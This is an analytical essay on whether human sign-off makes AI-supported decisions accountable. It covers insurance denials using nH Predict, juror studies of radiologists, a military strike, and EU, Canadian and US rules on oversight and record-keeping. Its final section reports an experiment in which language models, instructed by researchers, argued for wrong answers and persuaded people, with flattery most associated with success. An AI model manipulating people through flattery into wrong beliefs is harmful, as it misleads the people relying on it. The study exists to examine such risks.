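But a signature proves only who approved the decision. To blame that person for the mistake, a forum also has to assume that they knew or could have found out what was wrong, that they could have changed the result, and that they had a fair chance to object.

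The officer in the loan case did not know about the mix-up but could have learned of it by opening the letter. Whether the officer can be excused for not knowing depends on whether four minutes was enough time to go through the documents. If the applicant had sent no letter, nothing in the file would have revealed the error, and the signature would not show that the officer was at fault.

The officer controlled the result in that the lender would have accepted an approval, but had no say over the bureau's data, the 25 per cent ceiling or the queue. Where officers are blamed more for a wrong override than for a wrong acceptance, their right to object is mainly a formality.

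Safety specialists apply a substitution test in such cases by asking whether another competent person in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. The lender can find out by planting similar errors and counting how many officers miss them. An officer who overlooks a letter like this one has something to explain if only one in 20 officers would miss it, but if 15 in 20 would, the manager who designed the job has more to explain than whoever signed.

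### nH Predict and the nursing-home patients

Medicare Advantage plans are privately run and provide public health cover for older Americans. One dispute over them is about whether the doctors who signed refusals of cover had really made those decisions. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, uses a tool called nH Predict to manage nursing-home stays for several of the insurers.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated the tool in articles reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients, and estimates how long the patient will stay and when they should go home. In 2019 it estimated a stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th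 day. Medical notes from that month recorded extreme pain and that she could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for over three weeks of care.

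A doctor took part in that decision, and citing an estimate doesn't prove that the doctor relied on it. Walter's case also predates UnitedHealth's purchase of NaviHealth. But the estimate had reached the doctor, whose judgement was supposed to be separate from it.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the company's procedure. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, deal with patients and nursing homes. A coordinator may approve further care but may not deny it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. The director makes an individual decision using Medicare's criteria and, the company states, "without relying on nH Predict". Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help set when they review a patient's case.

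In principle, this division of duties favours the patient, because one person can approve care but refusing it takes two. Its value in practice depends on the pressure on the coordinators. STAT found that NaviHealth told them to keep stays within 3 per cent, and later 1 per cent, of the days the algorithm projected, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). The physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed longer. According to STAT's own summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, staff who did not keep to the projections faced dismissal.

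The narrower target leaves very little room for extra days. If a coordinator has 50 patients with an average projection of 16.6 days, the total is 830 days. A 3 per cent margin allows about 25 extra days across the group. A 1 per cent margin allows about eight, so a single patient who needs nine more days would exceed it.

Such a target could influence denials even if coordinators never issue a denial themselves. The coordinator decides when to review a patient, gathers the nursing home's documents and chooses whether to refer the case. A medical director may then apply Medicare's criteria conscientiously, but to files that arrive when they do because of the predicted discharge date. So UnitedHealth's account and STAT's could both be partly true.

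### What the Senate and the court have established

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. These figures cover requests for approval before care begins, whereas STAT's targets applied to stays under way. A January 2022 presentation showed a coordinator using nH Predict to choose where a patient should go after hospital. UnitedHealth told the court that its medical directors never relied on the tool to deny requests for prior approval, and that coordinators stopped using it for those requests in May 2023.

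The subcommittee did not determine whether software or people drove the increase, but called the figures troubling either way. It warned that nurses and doctors may face pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations, even if insurers use the algorithm only to approve requests.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law takes precedence, but let the contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had stated in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case now depends on whether they did.

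UnitedHealth objected to handing over the coordinators' performance targets, arguing that coordinators cannot deny care and so have no bearing on how physicians do. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) rejected that argument in March. It required the company to produce records on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about such care, and to name those involved in denials for 300 patients. The company also had to identify the members of its internal AI Review Board and produce documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace physicians' judgement, but it did not have to disclose the source code. Staff targets may well be more useful than the algorithm as evidence of who decided.

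The patients make an unusual argument about loss in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026). They say they paid premiums for people to review their claims and received something worth less. On this theory, UnitedHealth could owe money even for denials that a careful physician would also have issued.

No court has yet ruled on what part nH Predict played. On 1 September, the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence concerning prices filed with regulators and asked both sides to propose new deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). In May, the court had given the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to proceed as a class and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026), but those dates may have slipped.

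Press reports often attribute a "90 per cent error rate" to nH Predict. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed but that only 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90 per cent figure can't be applied to the other 9,980 denials. It also measures denials rather than the tool's estimates. If the 0.2 per cent figure is right, though, the insurer almost never had to justify a denial.

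An appeal doesn't guarantee a careful review either. Dolores Millam had a broken leg, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her care shortly after the 15 days that the algorithm had predicted she would need. Her family lost the first two appeals, one of them to an outside review body, before a judge found that the insurer had given no good reason and ordered it to pay in full. By then she had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000.

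### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed

An insurer's doctor seldom has to answer for following an estimate, but a radiologist who disagrees with an AI system and misses something may have to answer to a jury. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how jurors might judge such a case.

*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) describes the first study, published in 2025, in which 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants were asked only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI across five versions, and the table gives the share who sided with the patient in four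 of them.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3 per cent | about 64 per cent |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0 per cent | about 64 per cent |
| The AI also found nothing, and 1 per cent of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0 per cent | 56.4 per cent |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9 per cent | 78.7 per cent |

Participants did not reliably blame the radiologist less when the AI system had also missed the abnormality. The AI's mistake made almost no difference to their answers about lung cancer, and the difference for the brain bleed could be due to chance. But when the AI had found the abnormality, they blamed the radiologist much more than one working without AI. In the fifth version, participants also learned that half of the AI's warnings are false alarms, which made them more lenient.

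Some extra blame is reasonable, because a radiologist with a warning on the screen has a reason to look again that a colleague without AI does not. The strength of that reason depends on how often the warnings are right, which jurors don't know unless someone tells them. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know that it errs. This explains the leniency about false alarms better than it explains the 34 per cent in the table. A system that is wrong in only 1 per cent of its all-clears sounds very good, so jurors may instead have concluded that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see.

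The second study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), varied how the radiologist worked. Its abstract describes a 50-year-old emergency patient whose brain scan the AI correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding, doctors gave a drug that made a bleed dangerous, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Half of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it.

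Nearly 75 per cent of participants told about one reading (106 of 142) judged that the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 53 per cent of those told about two (74 of 140). The gap is 22 percentage points, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33. The error, the warning and the injury were the same in both versions. The 53 per cent is close to the 56 per cent for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study, which suggests that two readings remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, although the studies used different participants.

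The experiment can't separate the effect of looking twice from the effect of forming a view before seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, adds that nobody knows whether two readings would help when the AI has also missed the abnormality. The participants read a short description online, without the evidence, argument and deliberation of a real trial, so the percentages are poor predictions of verdicts. The comparisons between versions are more trustworthy because the researchers assigned participants to them at random.

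### The AI's warning as evidence

These cases depend on a court being able to find out what the AI reported. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images in their archives. A lawyer for an injured patient can then show a jury exactly where the software marked the scan and when the radiologist cleared it.

Such a record is accurate but one-sided. Suppose a hospital's radiologists carefully review and reject 1,000 warnings a year, and ten turn out to be real bleeds. The other 990 patients avoid needless tests and have no reason to sue. A court sees only cases from the ten, and in each one a doctor appears to have ignored a correct warning. Hindsight makes this worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it themselves and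 find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both jury studies, believes this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you", Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Patients then face anxiety and unnecessary follow-up, and healthcare becomes more expensive for everyone.

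An earlier experiment also points towards deference to AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge physicians whose treatment decisions caused harm. When the AI recommended standard care, physicians who followed its advice were blamed less than those who rejected it. Physicians who rejected an unusual recommendation and gave standard care received no similar reduction in blame.

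All three experiments measured the reactions of potential jurors, not the behaviour of doctors. Radiologists evidently do disagree with AI in practice, since those in the German screening programme rejected about half of its alerts. But they had the support of a joint conference and did not work under the threat of an American jury. Deferring to the AI can also be reasonable. A second scan to rule out a brain bleed may be well worth doing before giving a dangerous drug, even if the warning is usually false.

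A hospital can make its archive fairer to staff by storing the AI's measured error rate alongside each warning and counting how many rejected warnings proved false. A radiologist can then show a court how reliable such warnings were at the time. The hospital can also record the radiologist's own reading, made before the AI's result appears. Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice takes longer. If radiologists started clicking through the first reading purely as legal protection, it would lose its medical value, and eventually perhaps its value in court.

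### Which kind of accountability improves judgement

Making people answer for their decisions can make them more careful or only more defensive. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this for people using automation in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants did a simulated flight task with a computer aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions afterwards missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Making people answer for their speed or for another part of the task did not have this benefit.

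Accountability helped only when people had to answer for the relevant part of their work. A lender that questions its officers only about how many files they clear should therefore not expect them to check the AI more carefully.

Results with professionals were weaker. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling airline pilots they would have to account for their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and those pilots may have been more careful in general. The study is still a reason to doubt that making experienced staff sign a new form will change how they work.

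Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under particular conditions. People have to know, before they form an opinion, that they will answer for it to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reach their decisions. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it, and when they learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves, they look for justifications.

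A target range within 1 per cent of a projection fails the condition that opinions be unknown, because staff know exactly which answer their managers prefer. The malpractice cases fall short because the jury is ill informed about radiology and already knows how the case ended.

Psychologists disagree about whether to judge people on their methods or their results. Much of the early work favoured methods, because fear of a bad result can make people cling to choices they should abandon. But in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters judged on accuracy did better than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those judged on their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others,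 and judging people on both kept some of each benefit.

Unlike the tournament, which could score every forecast, a lender cannot score its refusals. If it judged officers only on known results, they would answer for approved loans that went bad but never for sound applicants they turned away. For refusals, the lender has to examine how officers decided. For example, it could tell them in advance that an auditor will pick files at random and ask what evidence they considered. The auditor should not reveal beforehand whether a good answer agrees with the AI.

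### The strike on the school in Minab

Accountability requires that whoever judges a decision can get at the facts. In February 2026, as the US-Israeli war on Iran began, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people work on targets at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, but the pace is a reason to ask whether whoever approved the strike had a fair chance to object.

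Press reports citing US officials give several explanations: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The people who maintain information about targets would answer for the outdated intelligence, whoever received the warnings for ignoring them, and reviewers and the commanders who set the pace for relying too much on AI. All three explanations could be true, and a reviewer with more time might have noticed that the information was old.

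Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true even if Maven displayed the school as a target, because software can work as designed on outdated data. Even then, perhaps the designers should have made the system warn users about the age of the data.

Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A supplier can easily lack this knowledge, since the customer holds the records of how it used the model. But his statement about the human decision describes the general procedure and leaves open what that person saw, how long they had and whether they could have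 known that the building was a school. The Pentagon is best placed to answer those questions and is the organisation that has to account for the strike, but by 26 November it had not released its findings.

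## What the law requires to be divided and recorded

Anyone who questions a decision needs records of it, and organisations don't always keep them or hand them over willingly. Some laws therefore specify what organisations must record about AI-supported decisions, and a few also specify which roles must be kept separate. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers an unusually wide range of these decisions.

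### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are standalone systems used for purposes listed in the Act, which include employment, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, according to the law firm Cooley. Others are built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A high-risk AI system remains high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that the European Commission's draft guidelines classify a system only by its intended purpose and treat human oversight as a requirement for systems already classed as high-risk. Providers can claim an exemption, based on their own assessment, for systems that do a narrow or preparatory task. The credit model in the loan case could not qualify because it profiles individuals.

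These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, exempts systems already on the market by those dates unless their design changes significantly. A lender that installs a credit model in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could use it for years without being subject to these duties. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

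### What the logs contain and how long they last

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must cover events that help identify risks or major changes to the system, track its performance after sale, and monitor its use. For most systems, the Act gives no further list. In the loan case, logging times, model versions and scores might be enough to comply. Article 12 does not expressly require the lender to keep the paragraph the officer read or the officer's view before reading it, so a lender could comply with a log that falls well short of an audit trail.

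The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets out the deployer's duty (European Commission, *Article 26*), and Article 19 sets out the provider's (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). Regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

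The provider must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. An applicant who learns a year after a refusal that the credit file was wrong may find that the log of the decision no longer exists, even though the system's documentation does. A regulator could insist that logs be kept for longer than six months, because the retention period for logs must suit the system's purpose and people often learn of such errors late.

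National authorities can ask the provider for the logs it controls, and the deployer must cooperate with those authorities. Bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can obtain documents through the national market surveillance authority, which may request them from either company. The Act gives the applicant no right to see the log.

### What counts as oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The duty mainly concerns what the design makes possible, so a lender's system may comply fully even if its officers can override it but never do.

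Oversight need not involve examining each decision either. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides employees' pay rises, where the overseer would check only that the results stay within a set level of parity. This check can reveal a pattern of unfairness, but it would not have found the letter in the loan file.

The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but may organise its own staff and resources. A regulator could argue that four minutes a file does not give officers the necessary support, and the lender could reply that the Act lets it decide its own staffing. Lenders that use AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness must also describe their oversight and complaints procedures in an impact assessment before first use, and notify the authority of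 the results. Those results describe the planned procedures but do not show how many officers follow them.

### Two people and one face match

The Act requires a second person for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people without their active involvement by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

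In an invented example, a stadium compares faces at the gate with photographs of banned supporters. Over a season, the system wrongly matches 20 innocent people to banned supporters they resemble. Each time, two guards see the same screen, which shows the camera image, the photograph and the words "94 per cent match". Neither guard knows what the other will answer, and both must confirm the match before anyone turns the person away.

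Suppose the system wrongly matches 20 innocent people, and each guard accepts a wrong match 60 per cent of the time after seeing the system's answer. One guard alone would turn away 12 of them. If two guards had to agree, they would turn away about seven, because both would accept a wrong match in 36 per cent of cases. That estimate is optimistic because an especially close lookalike is likely to fool both guards. A second guard is worth having, but protects people far less than the phrase "two-person check" suggests.

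The stadium could do better by showing one guard the camera image beside six unlabelled photographs from the database and asking which, if any, shows the same person. If the guard picked the system's wrong match only 10 per cent of the time, the stadium would turn away about one innocent person in the season. The guard would also miss some supporters who really were banned, so the stadium would have to weigh letting them in against turning innocent people away.

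It is unclear whether the law requires anything of this kind. The word "separately" supports a strict reading, as does the Act's warning about automation bias. But the Act does not mention the order in which people see things, and Recital 73, an explanatory paragraph that guides interpretation but is not binding, supports a looser reading under which the two guards at one screen comply. The recital allows both people to come from one organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. It adds that the check should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays", and that it could be enough for the system to log the separate verifications automatically.

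Under the rule, nobody may act on a match until two competent people with the authority to reject it have confirmed it. The deployer decides what the two people see first, how long they have, whether one manages the other and whether they must give reasons.

The log would show little about these choices. For these systems, Article 12 requires it to record at least the start and end of each period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified it. If the stadium treats each match day as one period of use, the log need not show how long each guard looked, so two guards who compared the faces carefully would leave the same entries as two who clicked "confirm" at once.

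National or EU lawmakers can also waive the check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match in these settings can lead to arrest or detention. The argument for the exception is that a second verification may take too long when officers are looking for a dangerous person or a missing child.

Police remain subject to another form of separation. When they use such a system on recorded images to search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. This requirement does not apply to the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Police must record each use in the case file, and may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone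 solely on the system's output. A judge who authorises a search in advance decides before there is a match, so the match cannot influence the decision, but the judge also cannot check whether it is correct.

### The right to an explanation

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the applicant in the loan case would have a right to obtain from the lender "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most stand-alone high-risk systems, provided the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

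A useful answer would mention the two missed payments, which the applicant would recognise as someone else's, and explain that the officer saw the recommendation before deciding. The lender might instead reply that "a member of staff made the decision with the help of a credit model", which is true but does not help the applicant. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which this reply would not do. Lenders that have kept only a list of technical events may be unable to offer much more.

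It is unclear when this right begins. The postponement covers the part of the Act that classifies high-risk systems and sets out the duties above. Article 86 is in a different part, and most of the remaining rules took effect on 2 August 2026, so as the Act is worded, the right may already exist. A lender could object that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that the right therefore has nothing to apply to yet.

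The right in Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and EU data protection law provides something similar. According to a contribution AlgoSoc published before the Act was adopted, Article 86 could still be useful even if that earlier right exists. Article 86 probably adds most for decisions in which a person takes a real part, because the earlier right is aimed at automated decisions.

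### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation may make a significant decision by automated means alone only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person affected explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, that person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. These restrictions do not apply when a human really makes the decision, which gives a lender, for example, a reason to involve an officer even if the officer changes nothing.

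In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice treated a credit score as the decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court did not set a percentage of recommendations that a lender must follow to meet that test. If officers accept 99 of every 100, the lender can still argue that they examined each file and that the model is accurate. The judgment also concerned a score bought from another company. When a bank uses its own model, there is no separate agency to hold responsible, and the question is whether the officer was really involved in the decision.

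In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's claim that its staff reviewed decisions to deactivate drivers suspected of fraud. The court found the review to be little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or were qualified to judge. Uber had to produce evidence of how the reviewers worked, because their sign-off alone was not enough.

The EU court ruled on credit scoring again in February 2025, in a case about the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian applicant a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula does not provide one. It suggested that telling the person how different data would have changed the result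 might be enough. In the loan case, that would mean telling the applicant that they would have passed without the missed payments. An agency that claims trade secrecy must now disclose the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

These rules may loosen. In November 2025 the Commission proposed allowing automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if a person could have made them. Kowalski reports that the European Parliament was still considering the proposal in August 2026.

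### Canada's final human decision

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems in federal departments that support officials as well as those that replace them. It sorts these systems into four levels by their likely impact on people's rights, health, economic interests and the environment. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, where harm is hard or impossible to reverse.

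This settles who has formal authority, but an official who looks at a recommendation for five seconds and clicks "refuse" has still made the final decision. The directive's other requirements do more to expose a poor system. Departments must publish an impact assessment, obtain expert review of systems above the lowest impact level, and give a meaningful explanation when they refuse someone a benefit or service. They must also secure the right to test proprietary software and to let outsiders audit it, a right SCHUFA's clients did not have.

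### Independent validation in American banks

American bank regulators focused on models rather than individual decisions. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that asked banks to have objective, well-informed people subject their models to "effective challenge". The regulators said these people need an incentive to find faults, the competence to find them and enough influence to get them corrected. A checker needs much the same conditions to be useful.

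The people who validated a model were generally not supposed to be the people who built or used it. Validators examined the model's assumptions and data, and compared its predictions with what happened. They might have discovered that the credit model could not take account of a disputed record, a fault that affects every applicant with a letter. But they would not have looked at individual applicants' letters, so validation complements a second look at the file without replacing it.

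In April 2026, regulators replaced the 2011 text with revised guidance that excludes generative AI. In the loan case, the new guidance would cover the credit model but not the language model that writes the persuasive paragraph.

### California's four years of records

Since October 2025, California's employment discrimination regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months. The regulations cover systems that only help a person decide, and the data include the system's inputs and outputs. A rejected job applicant who sues two years later should therefore be able to obtain the score. The regulations don't require employers to involve a second person in the decision or to record what the recruiter thought before seeing the score.

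Separate California privacy regulations, which businesses must follow from January 2027, impose extra duties when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid these duties, a business needs someone who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reads only the score does not meet that standard.

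| Rule | Who must be separate | What to keep, and for how long | Who may inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | Nobody within the deployer | Logs, at least six months; provider's technical documentation, ten years | National authorities |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two people who verify each match | The same, with the matched input and the verifiers' names in the log | National authorities |
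| GDPR, Article 22 | Nobody, but a person must really take part | Evidence of compliance, with no fixed period | Data protection authorities and courts; people can request their own data |
| Canada's directive | Expert reviewers from the system's developers | Documentation of decisions; privacy rules set at least two years for personal data used in them | The department and auditors it authorises; the public sees the impact assessment |
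| US bank guidance of 2011 | Validators from a model's developers and users | Documentation of models and their validation, with no fixed period | Internal audit and bank supervisors |
| California's employment regulations | Nobody | Inputs, outputs and personnel records, four years | The state's civil rights agency; claimants through the courts |

### The dispute over burden and delay

The EU said it postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to Cooley, companies and member states had raised concerns because, without the standards, companies did not know how to demonstrate compliance. If the duties had started on time, companies would have had to pay for assessments that might later prove to be the wrong ones.

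This argument supports delaying formal assessments better than it supports delaying records. A lender can record which model version it used and who approved a refusal without a European standard. During the 16-month postponement, people will continue to receive decisions they can't easily challenge, which is why BEUC demanded a right to an explanation. A lender that makes 1,000 decisions each working day would make about 333,000 in that time.

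American officials have also weighed protection against the burden of compliance. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told community banks that they did not have to validate every model each year. The same month, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required a human reviewer for dismissals and disciplinary decisions based on automated systems, objecting that its notification rules would apply to even the most innocuous tools.

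The EDPS warns that rules based on simplistic assumptions about human oversight leave developers and operators unsure what to do and can fail the people affected. It considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. The AI Act's two-person check and Canada's final human decision do not ensure this, because organisations can satisfy them by proving that someone confirmed the result. California's employment regulations require records but no review. The courts' application of Article 22 comes closer to requiring effective review because they look at what the reviewer did. The 2011 bank guidance called for comparing predictions with outcomes, but to test the model, not the people using it.

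None of these rules expressly requires an organisation to measure how many of the system's mistakes its reviewers catch. Measuring this need not take long. Officers could review 50 files with planted errors in three hours and 20 minutes, at four minutes each, though someone would also have to prepare the files. A regulator that required this would have to decide what catch rate is good enough, which is difficult when some errors are much harder to spot than others. A lender that chose its own test files could make them easy, so someone outside the lending department would have to choose them.

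## Trust: who has reason to believe the records

Even if a lender planted fair test errors, caught most of them and published the result, everyone outside the lending department would still have to decide whether to believe it. Trustworthiness is whether advice or an institution deserves to be trusted. It differs from both trust and reliance, and an organisation can gain trust without becoming more trustworthy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust* (2002) that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust.

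A promise does little to help people judge whether to trust an organisation. Suppose a lender mishandles 10 refusals in every 100 and tells all 100 applicants that a member of staff carefully reviewed their case. Everyone gets the same assurance, so an applicant who reads it still has a 10 per cent chance of having had their case mishandled. Now suppose an auditor the lender doesn't control examines every refusal and exposes six of the ten bad ones. Of the 94 applicants who hear nothing from the auditor, four had their cases mishandled, or about 4 per cent. The auditor's silence gives these applicants some reason to trust that their case was handled properly, because the auditor would often have spoken up if it hadn't been.

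### What logging does to staff

A manager may promise not to blame anyone for an honest mistake, but managers leave or change their minds. A record that a loan officer was allowed only four minutes per file, and that the AI system never retrieved a relevant letter, could still protect the officer years later. It can do so only if the manager cannot edit the record and the officer can get a copy.

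Logging can deter deliberate misconduct. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 restaurants that installed software to flag suspected theft by staff. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing employees changed their behaviour. Evidence on ordinary work is less encouraging. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples of people under electronic monitoring and found more stress but no evidence of better performance. This is what we would expect if logging mainly affects people who know they are doing something wrong, unlike an officer who overlooks a letter without realising it.

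Records can also push people towards the option that is easiest to defend. Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer (2019) asked 950 managers in a public administration about their most important recent decisions. The managers reported that about a quarter of these decisions were defensive, meaning that they had chosen an option they thought second-best for the organisation because it protected them personally. The survey did not isolate the effect of record-keeping. But where staff expect more blame for overriding a system than for following it, a permanent record with their name on it gives them another reason to follow it.

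Staff may also fill the file with text that is little use to later readers. Michael Wang, Raman Khanna and Nader Najafi (2017) traced the source of the text in 23,630 progress notes at a Californian hospital. Clinicians had typed 18 per cent of it, copied 46 per cent and imported the rest from elsewhere in the system. Much of this copying is harmless, since a patient's history seldom changes overnight, but a reader can't tell whether anyone reconsidered a copied sentence that day.

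None of these studies looked at decisions supported by AI, so they can show what might go wrong in a lending office but not how often it would happen.

### Assistants that are always wrong

Staff also have to decide how far to trust the AI system itself. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that experience alone was not enough to teach participants this. They answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

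| | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by one that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Participants never learned it | 38 per cent | 48 per cent |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference. Participants tended to rely on the assistant heavily from the start and cut back only when they saw it fail. In another experiment, where everyone got feedback, language models persuaded people 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. Of the persuasive tactics the researchers examined, flattery was most closely associated with success.

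Jones and colleagues chose hard questions, of which a separate group of students had answered 47 per cent correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Participants therefore had little knowledge with which to catch a bad argument. An experienced loan officer has more, but almost never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. This puts the officer in the bottom row of the table for refusals, where the AI's mistakes stay hidden.

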